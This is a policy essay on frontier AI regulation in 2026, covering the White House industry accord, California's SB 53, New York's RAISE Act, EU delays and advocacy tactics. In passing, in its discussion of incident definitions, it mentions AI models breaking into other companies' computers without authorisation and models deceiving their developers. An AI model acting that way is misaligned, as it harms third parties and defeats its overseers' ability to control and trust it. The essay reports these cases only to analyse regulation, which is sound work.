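|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The companies, at regular meetings | The AI Safety Board |
| Who examines the models or controls | The company's own staff and an external auditor | The board, with access to new models at least 45 days before release |
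| Who hears about problems | A committee of the company's directors | The government, within 30 days of an incident, or 72 hours if it poses an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards and security controls |

Warner said the request had been "pared down as possible", and it was milder than several of the harder limits now in dispute. The board would have a right to see a model before its release, which is weaker than a requirement that developers obtain approval.

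Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected. Because one objection is enough to block a bill this way, the episode does not show how many senators supported it. Warner told the Senate that he had not spoken to a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still, but it is much easier for senators to agree that something must be done than to agree on a particular bill.

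According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. The accord was not among these reasons, which fit views he had held for years, and he said he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. The accord is therefore a poor explanation for the most visible defeat of an AI bill that day.

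Johnson's response is closer to what we would expect if the accord had displaced legislation. Outside the White House, he declined to outline any legislation and instead praised what he called a "statement of principles" from the industry, with its internal controls and layers of review. He promised that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate". When a reporter had asked about legislation two weeks earlier, he could offer only his opinion that companies could regulate themselves, but now he could point to a document. Still, he was no more opposed to a law than before, and Duball reports that he also gave reasons unrelated to the accord, saying that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

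Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saw the accord as the start of a process. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem, but thought it could help the industry work out which rules it could operate under, perhaps with a certification scheme like those for quality management. In mid-September he had already said that companies should first design their own rules and that Congress could then "codify some of them", with consequences for companies that broke them. This is the usual stepping-stone argument. But Tillis is retiring and will not be in the Senate in 2027 to vote to codify any rules.

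Other senators were unsatisfied. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before their share price. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic envisaged a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, and the company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord. Josh Hawley, a Republican, used a Washington Post article published that day to call for mandatory testing before deployment, and said he planned a bill on liability.

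### A start, a solution or a distraction?

The accord's strongest defender was David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the mission accomplished. Trump himself said that the executives understood "that they have to self-police". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. These officials treated the accord as a complete policy that did not need a law.

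Two signatories were more modest about the accord. Mark Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei also called it a start, and told reporters that the way to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". If company leaders had been asking for regulation mainly to protect themselves from blame, one might have expected them to present the accord as the answer.

A reasonable argument for the accord is that nobody yet knows how best to control frontier models, and companies can change their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The libertarian Cato Institute gave it a qualified welcome. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many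 ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but said that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Warner's bill would have let an expert board update technical standards without a new act of Congress, so flexibility alone does not settle the choice between the bill and the accord. The important difference is who can insist on a standard when meeting it becomes expensive. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, focused on this difference in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that chooses what an auditor examines can pass an honest audit without revealing its most serious problem.

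Wheeler had made a broader version of this argument about an earlier Trump administration plan. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he wrote, "Power does not regulate itself". He writes for the Brookings Institution, which receives unrestricted donations from Google and Meta, which both signed the accord, so his criticism at least did not serve those donors.

Other critics doubted the companies' motives or wanted different remedies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for liability, regulation and a change in the race that drives companies to take risks. Under a harsher headline, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), the progressive news site Common Dreams reported continuing calls for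 stronger action within hours of the signing.

European coverage contrasted the accord with binding law. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) pointed out that the same companies face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking EU rules. For a company with sales of $100 billion, the fine could reach $3 billion. The accord has no comparable penalty beyond embarrassment.

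### From October to early December

Trump had suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Its 31 December deadline for companies to hire external auditors made the accord more substantial, because journalists can ask each company on that day whether it has one. The deadline also gave officials a new reason to wait, since they can say that Congress should first see how the audits go.

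Trump's language softened after the accord, but not consistently. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). If the accord had relieved the pressure on Trump, he would have had little reason to concede more in November than in September. But he conceded only that some guardrails might be tolerable, and he did not endorse a bill.

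In Congress, the proposals became stricter. The FRONTIER Act discussed in mid-September would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, said then that it should "just be the start". Hashim and colleagues write that by early December, Trahan's revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws, although it still set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals went further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, the arrangement Cruz had objected to in September.

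Schatz had wanted Congress to take up the issue in the weeks between the November elections and the new year, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The late autumn texts are therefore probably meant mainly for the next Congress, and their sponsors can ask for more than they could pass in December.

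### Has the public become less worried?

An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). The poll shows that worry was widespread around the time of the accord, but it is much weaker evidence about the accord's effect. Polls take time to conduct and process, and this one was published only nine days after the signing, so some or all of the respondents may have answered before they could have heard of the accord.

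The question also fits the accord poorly, because the accord covers audits and contains nothing about slowing down. Someone whom the audits fully reassured about safety might still think AI was moving too fast for workers or schools.

Verasight asked a more suitable question in its June poll, in which 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Repeating that poll would help only a little. With about 1,700 people in each poll, chance could easily produce a difference of nearly three points, and the experiments suggest that a disputed pledge would shift opinion by no more than a few. The June poll also came before Meta's disclosure in August, Anthropic's in September and the news about the Australian website. If support rose to 84 per cent just before the accord and was back at 80 per cent a month later, a comparison with June would miss the fall.

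There is no sign that the public stopped wanting regulation, but the published polls could not have detected a modest decline. A large decline is unlikely because Americans already suspected that companies' proposals mainly served the companies, and they learned of the accord amid news about the failures it was supposed to prevent.

### Did campaigners settle for audits?

The critics who spoke publicly did not soften their position. They called the accord inadequate on the day, and Wheeler argued again a week later that self-regulation was not enough. But the people most hostile to an accord are also the most likely to comment on it, so news coverage would not show whether some donors gave less or some volunteers stayed at home because they thought Washington was acting. Campaign accounts and membership figures for the autumn would be better evidence, but most organisations publish them long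 afterwards, if at all.

The accord may also have redirected some demands towards improving it. On 9 November, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN called for rules to support the external audits. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by careless ones. His commercial interest in such rules makes his argument more useful as evidence of how an agreement might lead to harder limits. The accord created a potential market for audits, and a firm that hopes to sell them now has a reason to want binding standards.

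Such demands can also help a pledge's defenders, as better monitoring helped those of the German climate declaration. Rules for auditors would make the accord more trustworthy, which could make a law on audits more likely without making required approval before release any more likely. Campaigners have not yet moved to the narrower demand for audit rules in noticeable numbers, and they can support the autumn's stricter bills instead.

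### Did legislators lose interest?

The sponsors of AI bills kept pushing for a law after the accord. Warner, Schatz and Hawley pressed for binding rules on the day of the signing, and the bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would require more than Warner had called for. But sponsors are the members of Congress least likely to be reassured by an accord. If it weakened support for a law, the effect would show first among members who might have supported a moderate bill but decided to give the companies a chance instead.

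For that reason, the bill that matters most here is the one that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were preparing. The Senate's Republican leader and the chairman of the relevant committee backed it, so it had a better chance of reaching a vote than anything a Democrat could introduce alone. It was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. The accord may have removed the urgency, but Thune had doubted the bill's prospects two weeks earlier, and disagreement over state laws was enough to hold it up.

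Rep. Jay Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act is also hard to interpret. The accord might have given him a reason to step back, but he might equally have disliked the new powers for the government or the loss of the section on state laws. The revision made the bill stricter and, for the moment, less bipartisan, but both changes could have happened with or without the accord's influence.

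The accord may also have mattered less than the settled views of Johnson and Trump. Johnson controls most of what reaches the House floor. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Even if Warner's bill lost five Senate votes because of the accord, those votes would not have changed the outcome in 2026 unless Johnson and Trump had also changed their minds.

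### Who used the accord as a reason to wait?

Johnson, Sacks and the vice-president all presented self-regulation as an answer to the demand for action, and Johnson did so when reporters asked what Congress would do. Their statements are the clearest evidence in this case that people used a milestone as a substitute for a law. Duball calls the accord a "stopgap to federal legislation", and Basu describes it as Washington's response to the safety failures.

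All three already opposed new rules, or served a president who did. The accord gave them a more respectable argument, but it displaced legislation only if that argument persuaded someone who was otherwise ready to act. No member of Congress appears to have said publicly that the accord changed their mind about a bill. Members seldom admit such things, and one who stopped discussing a bill with Warner would leave no record.

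There is almost as little evidence that the accord helped the push for a law. Tillis hoped it would, and the sentence on codifying the steps invites legislation. But the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead of the accord's private auditors, and none of the four layers includes anything like approval before release. The summer's incidents seem to have influenced the autumn's bills more than anything the companies signed did.

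### What would have happened without it?

Pressure for a law stayed high after the accord but might have been higher without it. Incidents, an election and a series of company disclosures all affected American politics in the same few months, and any of them could have hidden the accord's effect.

Britain is a rough comparison. It had the same companies and the same alarming news, and its government also resisted a law, but it had no new company accord that September. Parliamentary pressure kept growing there until at least 18 November, when MPs on the business committee published their list of ten gaps. In the United States, the bills grew stricter over roughly the same weeks. This is modest evidence that the accord did not greatly weaken the push for a law, because the two countries should have diverged if it had satisfied American legislators.

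The comparison has obvious weaknesses. British MPs could also read about the American accord, and Britain already had voluntary testing agreements with some of the same companies. Britain's governing party had promised a law, whereas the American president opposed one. A better comparison would be a country with a similar legislature and similar alarm whose politicians had never heard of the accord, but no such country exists because the world's best-known AI companies signed it.

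## Can a modest AI law become an argument against a stricter one?

Critics of the White House accord could point out that nobody can enforce it. That objection doesn't apply to a binding law, so its sponsors can say with some justification that they have dealt with the problem, and legislators elsewhere can copy it without asking whether it goes far enough. Unlike a pledge, a law can also override the laws of lower levels of government, which is called *legal preemption*. A modest national statute could therefore cancel stricter state rules even if most voters still wanted them.

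California is a good place to look for these effects. Its legislature passed two frontier AI bills in two years, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one and signed the milder one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This was weaker than requiring approval before release, because the developer would have judged the risk itself. But the state's attorney general could have gone to court to stop a violation or recover damages.

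Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He set up a group of experts to provide one. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the group recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and its report helped lay the groundwork for SB 53. Sen. Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

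SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) does not set a level of safety that the framework must achieve, so a company can write an undemanding framework and comply with it. But a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which makes a voluntary commitment enforceable. The legislature found that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, but that some were not reporting enough.

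The table compares the two California bills with New York's RAISE Act, which changed greatly between its passage and its final form.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
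| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

SB 1047's penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or threatened public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, they could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty, though several violations could add up to more.

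SB 53 was stricter as a draft. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators later dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so the modest law already prevents stricter local rules within California. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the reduced version.

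SB 53 cannot have displaced SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. It might have displaced another attempt at the same rules, but Newsom would still have been governor, and he had already rejected them once. A more plausible complaint is that his promise of a better-informed law made the veto easier to defend. Even so, the promise led to a statute within a year, which most of the AI summits did not.

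### Who called it enough?

Newsom presented SB 53 as finished work. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said that the legislation "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry grow. His office called it "a model for the nation to follow". Calling the law balanced implies that a stricter one would lean too far toward protection, though Newsom did not say that California should never go further. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend annual updates to which models and companies are covered, but only the legislature can adopt them.

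Wiener praised the law for combining innovation with guardrails. The legislators acknowledged in its findings that more legislation might be needed if smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, became dangerous. They did not say that the companies already covered might need stricter duties in the future.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, gave the clearest description of California's SB 53 as a first step. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), he said New York had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", although some in industry had been trying to claim it was. This is an opponent's account of what companies argued, so it is weaker evidence than a statement of their own. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists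 had asked for New York's bill to resemble California's, arguing that state laws should be uniform.

### How California's law reached New York

In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) that would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Three months later California enacted SB 53, and Gov. Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the New York bill by proposing a nearly word-for-word copy of the California law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text.

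When Hochul signed the bill in December, she said that it built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. She also had an objection to the original bill that did not depend on California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, which said that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves a lot for courts to decide, though they apply similar standards of care in many other fields.

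The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it. It dropped the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The main duties now depend on a company's revenue instead of what it spends on training. The June version would have fully covered a startup that had spent $200 million training a model but earned $50 million a year. The final version doesn't require that startup to publish a safety framework.

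Legislators did win some things back. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. They must describe their safety measures in detail. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the department can write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This only registers them, and the office does not have to find the model safe, but New York gets a list of the companies and a staff that they pay for.

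The shorter deadline achieves less than it appears to, because New York also adopted California's definition of an incident. The June version included unauthorised behaviour by a model if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final version, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. On a plain reading, a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would often not count as an incident, although such break-ins caused much of the alarm in 2026.

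### Did SB 53 become a ceiling?

New York went beyond SB 53 within three months, with faster reporting, higher penalties for repeat violations and a dedicated office, so the strong form of the claim that SB 53 became a ceiling is wrong. Sen. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, called New York's law the strongest in the country. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier.

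The number of new state laws is little help in answering this question, because most AI laws don't concern frontier models. For example, the law firm Sidley reports that Pennsylvania enacted a ban on deceptive AI advertising in October 2026. Such a law shows that states are still willing to legislate, but not that they want harder limits on developers.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that states have strengthened the kind of transparency law California passed but have not adopted the harder limits it rejected. New York is the strongest example because both chambers of its legislature had approved a release ban before the governor replaced it with California's approach.

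Whether SB 53 caused that loss depends on what Hochul would have done without it. She might have negotiated over the original text and kept a more precise release ban, in which case California's law displaced a harder limit. Or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did with a similar one before SB 53 existed, in which case California's law saved the RAISE Act. Her reported veto threat makes the second possibility credible, but governors also threaten vetoes to get better terms. California's example may well have reduced the chances of New York ending up with either no law or a strict one.

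### The case for one set of rules

Companies have good reasons to want uniform rules. A developer usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so 50 state laws could mean 50 definitions of a frontier model and 50 offices to notify. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that matching the two laws may make compliance easier. Uniform reporting requirements also make it easier for officials and researchers to compare companies' reports. There is also a democratic argument for national rules, because if California's rules effectively govern a product throughout the country, people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. A national regulator could also draw on intelligence about foreign threats that states do not have.

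Uniform rules don't have to be weak. States could adopt New York's reporting deadline as easily as California's. Many differences between state laws are also easy to handle, because a company can meet the stricter standard everywhere. For example, a company that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Uniformity matters more if states define the same thing in incompatible ways, or if one state requires something that another forbids.

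The California and New York laws also include a way to reduce duplication. Each state can let a company report incidents under a federal rule instead, if that rule is about as strict as the state's or stricter. If Congress or a federal agency set a serious reporting standard, companies could have one main set of reporting duties, and Congress wouldn't need to cancel the state laws.

### The attempts to override the states

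A national law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Those who want to override state AI laws have repeatedly asked for a ceiling. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of many state AI laws for ten years. The halt came with no federal safety rules in return, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Republicans were promoting a new version that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass that one either.

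President Trump then tried to act without Congress. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) called his December 2025 order a particular threat to California, which had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president's order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the constitution or a valid federal rule. EPIC, a privacy organisation, makes this argument and has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

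Supporters of overriding state AI laws have since offered more in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Neither California nor New York requires outside audits, so on this point the draft was stricter than the laws it would have suspended.

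This is some evidence that modest state laws can help bring about federal rules. Companies that dislike differing state rules have a reason to accept a national law, and Congress can ask for audits in return for uniformity. Without any state laws, an override would have been worth much less to these companies. But the same bargain could also prevent stricter state rules for years. Counted from June 2026, a three-year override would have lasted until mid-2029, which is longer than the period that spans all the AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi. During that time, states could not have responded to a new danger with stricter rules on development.

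House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected the offer within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Talk of a national standard has not persuaded the largest states to wait, either. Hochul and Newsom's office cited the federal government's failure to act as a reason for passing their states' laws.

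As of early December 2026, no federal law overrode state AI laws. Sen. Ted Cruz had raised the "patchwork" of state rules when he blocked Sen. Mark Warner's bill in September, but none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress that autumn would override stronger state laws. The next Congress could revive the idea. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to survive the Democrats' midterm gains, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

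If Congress passes a modest AI law, whether it overrides state law will matter as much as its safety rules. Campaigners could still seek stricter limits in California or New York if the law let states go further, but an override would block those limits whether or not the federal law reassured anyone.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU wrote demanding rules into its AI Act but scheduled them to start in stages. The Act became law in 2024, and the European Commission celebrated it as the world's first comprehensive AI law. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties on providers of general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due in August 2026. They require providers to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess whether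 a system complies before selling it.

The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to check each model against that level before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Unlike a company that stays out of the White House accord, Meta must still obey the law behind the code and show in some other way that it does.

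Even in the EU, the duties took effect before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so it had no power to fine OpenAI over the incident that the company did not report in May.

In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. Its main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It was also under pressure from companies, European leaders worried about competitiveness, and the Trump administration. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

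The celebration of the AI Act in 2024 may have made the delay easier. European leaders had already received credit for regulating AI, and changing a law's dates attracts much less attention than repealing it. But missing standards and lobbying are enough to explain the delay, and both would have existed without the celebration. The delay also did not affect the duties closest to the harder limits on frontier AI, so Europe is weak evidence that a celebrated law puts those limits at risk.

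The Act also gave the postponed rules some protection. They would have taken effect automatically in August 2026, so their opponents had to win a majority for an amendment before then. The rules remain in the law with new dates. The audits that California legislators considered had no such protection because they were still only part of a draft, and they were removed in less than two months.

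## How do advocates keep harder limits on the agenda?

When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, they stayed in the law with new dates. But a limit that no legislature has passed stays under discussion only while somebody keeps asking for it. Advocates include campaign groups, members of parliament, some heads of government and, in the United States, state attorneys general. Experiments on environmental policy have tested two of their tactics: explaining how little a voluntary measure achieves, and accusing companies of exaggerating. The evidence on the other tactics comes from a few cases, most of them unfinished.

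### Welcoming an agreement and listing its gaps

Many leaders called for stronger control of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), replying for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but added that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". A reply like this is more useful with a list of specific gaps, because a general complaint gives reporters and legislators nothing specific to ask about. British MPs, for example, praised the AI Security Institute and then named ten gaps in the country's arrangements, each of which ministers could be asked to address.

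The list is meant to stop people from concluding that the problem is solved. Climate campaigners face the same difficulty when they promote household energy saving, and Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, drew four pieces of advice for them from earlier research:

- Promote a few specific actions that make a real difference.
- Tell people accurately how much those actions achieve.
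- Choose actions that people will see as related to the policy, and explain the connection.
- Present the action and the policy as steps towards the same larger goal.

The second has the most direct support. In the experiment by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, the nudge that lowered support for a carbon tax was a scheme to supply households with renewable electricity. When the researchers added that the scheme would cut emissions only slightly, support for the tax no longer fell. People did not turn against the scheme either, which suggests that advocates can call a measure small without destroying support for it. Raimi reports a similar result for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions by less when researchers told people that it could not solve climate change alone.

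The evidence for the other advice is less direct. People who agree to one green action are more willing to take a second if the two are very similar, but most of this research looks at a second behaviour rather than support for a law. Appeals to the environment have sometimes raised support for environmental policy. Appeals to save money on energy bills have lowered it or left it unchanged, perhaps because people don't connect a cheaper bill with a climate law.

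An advocate following this advice on the White House accord would say that outside audits are useful, that a bad audit result cannot stop a release under the accord, and that a law is needed to keep a dangerous model off the market. If the advocate praised audits mainly for making customers trust AI, the argument would no longer connect audits to the need for a law.

Raimi assembled these guidelines from separate studies and did not test them together. They also concern household behaviour, and Raimi notes that crowding out is often small. In practice, a minister can quote an advocate's welcome and leave out the list, whereas participants in an experiment read the whole message.

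### Keeping score of promises

Advocates can also check what companies do after they sign. Examples include the scores for the White House commitments, METR's count of safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades leading companies.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had opened an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. It replied to the letter that it was honouring its commitments. The accusation was easier to dispute because the Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. British MPs have since questioned several developers about compulsory testing,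 but the letter's influence is unclear because Anthropic's refusal of early access had given them a more recent reason to ask.

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested whether accusations of this kind make the public want a law. It surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read that retailers were voluntarily cutting plastic packaging, or that car importers were promoting cleaner cars. A third group read the same claims followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of exaggerating. In the retail version, the article argued that paper packaging was no better for the environment than plastic and that shops were selling their customers a clear conscience.

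The table shows how the accusation changed average answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text.

| Statement | Packaging | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' voluntary measures work | −0.83 | −0.54 |
| Companies should have to report publicly on their efforts | −0.19 | +0.24 |
| Legislation should drastically reduce use of the product | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Consumers are responsible for reducing the harm | +0.42 | +0.06 |

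People clearly lost faith in the companies' measures, but they hardly changed their minds about regulation. None of the four changes in support for a law was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. When Kolcava compared the accusation with the companies' claims alone, however, support for compulsory reporting by car importers was 0.27 points higher, about 4.5 points on a 0–100 scale, and this difference was significant.

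One reason may be that support for legislation on disposable products was already high, at 5.1 out of 7, and had little room to rise. American support for letting the government block a risky AI system is also high, so accusations against AI companies may not raise it much either. The packaging group also put more responsibility on consumers after the accusation, perhaps because people felt they should make up for the companies' failure by shopping differently. That response is less likely for frontier AI, since nobody can reduce the risk of a catastrophe much by choosing another chatbot.

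The effect also differed by politics. People on the left tended to support regulation less after reading the companies' claims, and the accusation only returned their support to about where it would have been without either text. Among people on the right, who started with less support, the accusation increased it somewhat. Kolcava did not assign people's politics at random, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for AI, such accusations would mostly restore support that a pledge had weakened among existing supporters, and might win over a few sceptics.

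The experiment tested how one article affected the general public, while the letter about Google came from legislators and put pressure on a company. Kolcava concludes that organising petitions and campaigns matters more than hoping for a broad shift in public opinion, which is a reason to prefer the letter to a scorecard that nobody uses.

When advocates track whether companies keep their promises, a company that made an exact promise is the easiest to catch breaking it, so its lawyers may write a vaguer one next time. Tracking promises can also narrow a campaign, as happened with German industry's climate pledge.

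### Demanding a fixed limit

Some advocates avoid arguing over the details of pledges by asking for something no pledge provides. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, joined a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that no AI developer may cross, with robust enforcement. They wanted the limits to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so no one had to reject weaker agreements to support the call. But Wikiwand's *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the call did not specify the lines.

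A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

Governments have less than four weeks left to meet the red lines deadline, and no agreement is in sight. UN officials have taken up parts of the demand for red lines. In September 2026, human rights chief Volker Türk called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a risk management framework within a year. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, 2026, *UN chief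 calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

Even if governments keep to that timetable, they will finish almost a year after the campaigners' deadline, and perhaps with something weaker. A framework can set rules for how a company manages a dangerous capability without requiring it to stop. Governments also promised shared risk thresholds at Seoul, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, but later dropped the work.

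The ban on superintelligence proposed in an open letter now has support among legislators, including US Senator Bernie Sanders and more than 70 British MPs and peers, who asked their prime minister to back one. Neither government has agreed. The summer's hacking incidents probably did more than the letter to persuade legislators, but the letter gave them a specific demand to adopt.

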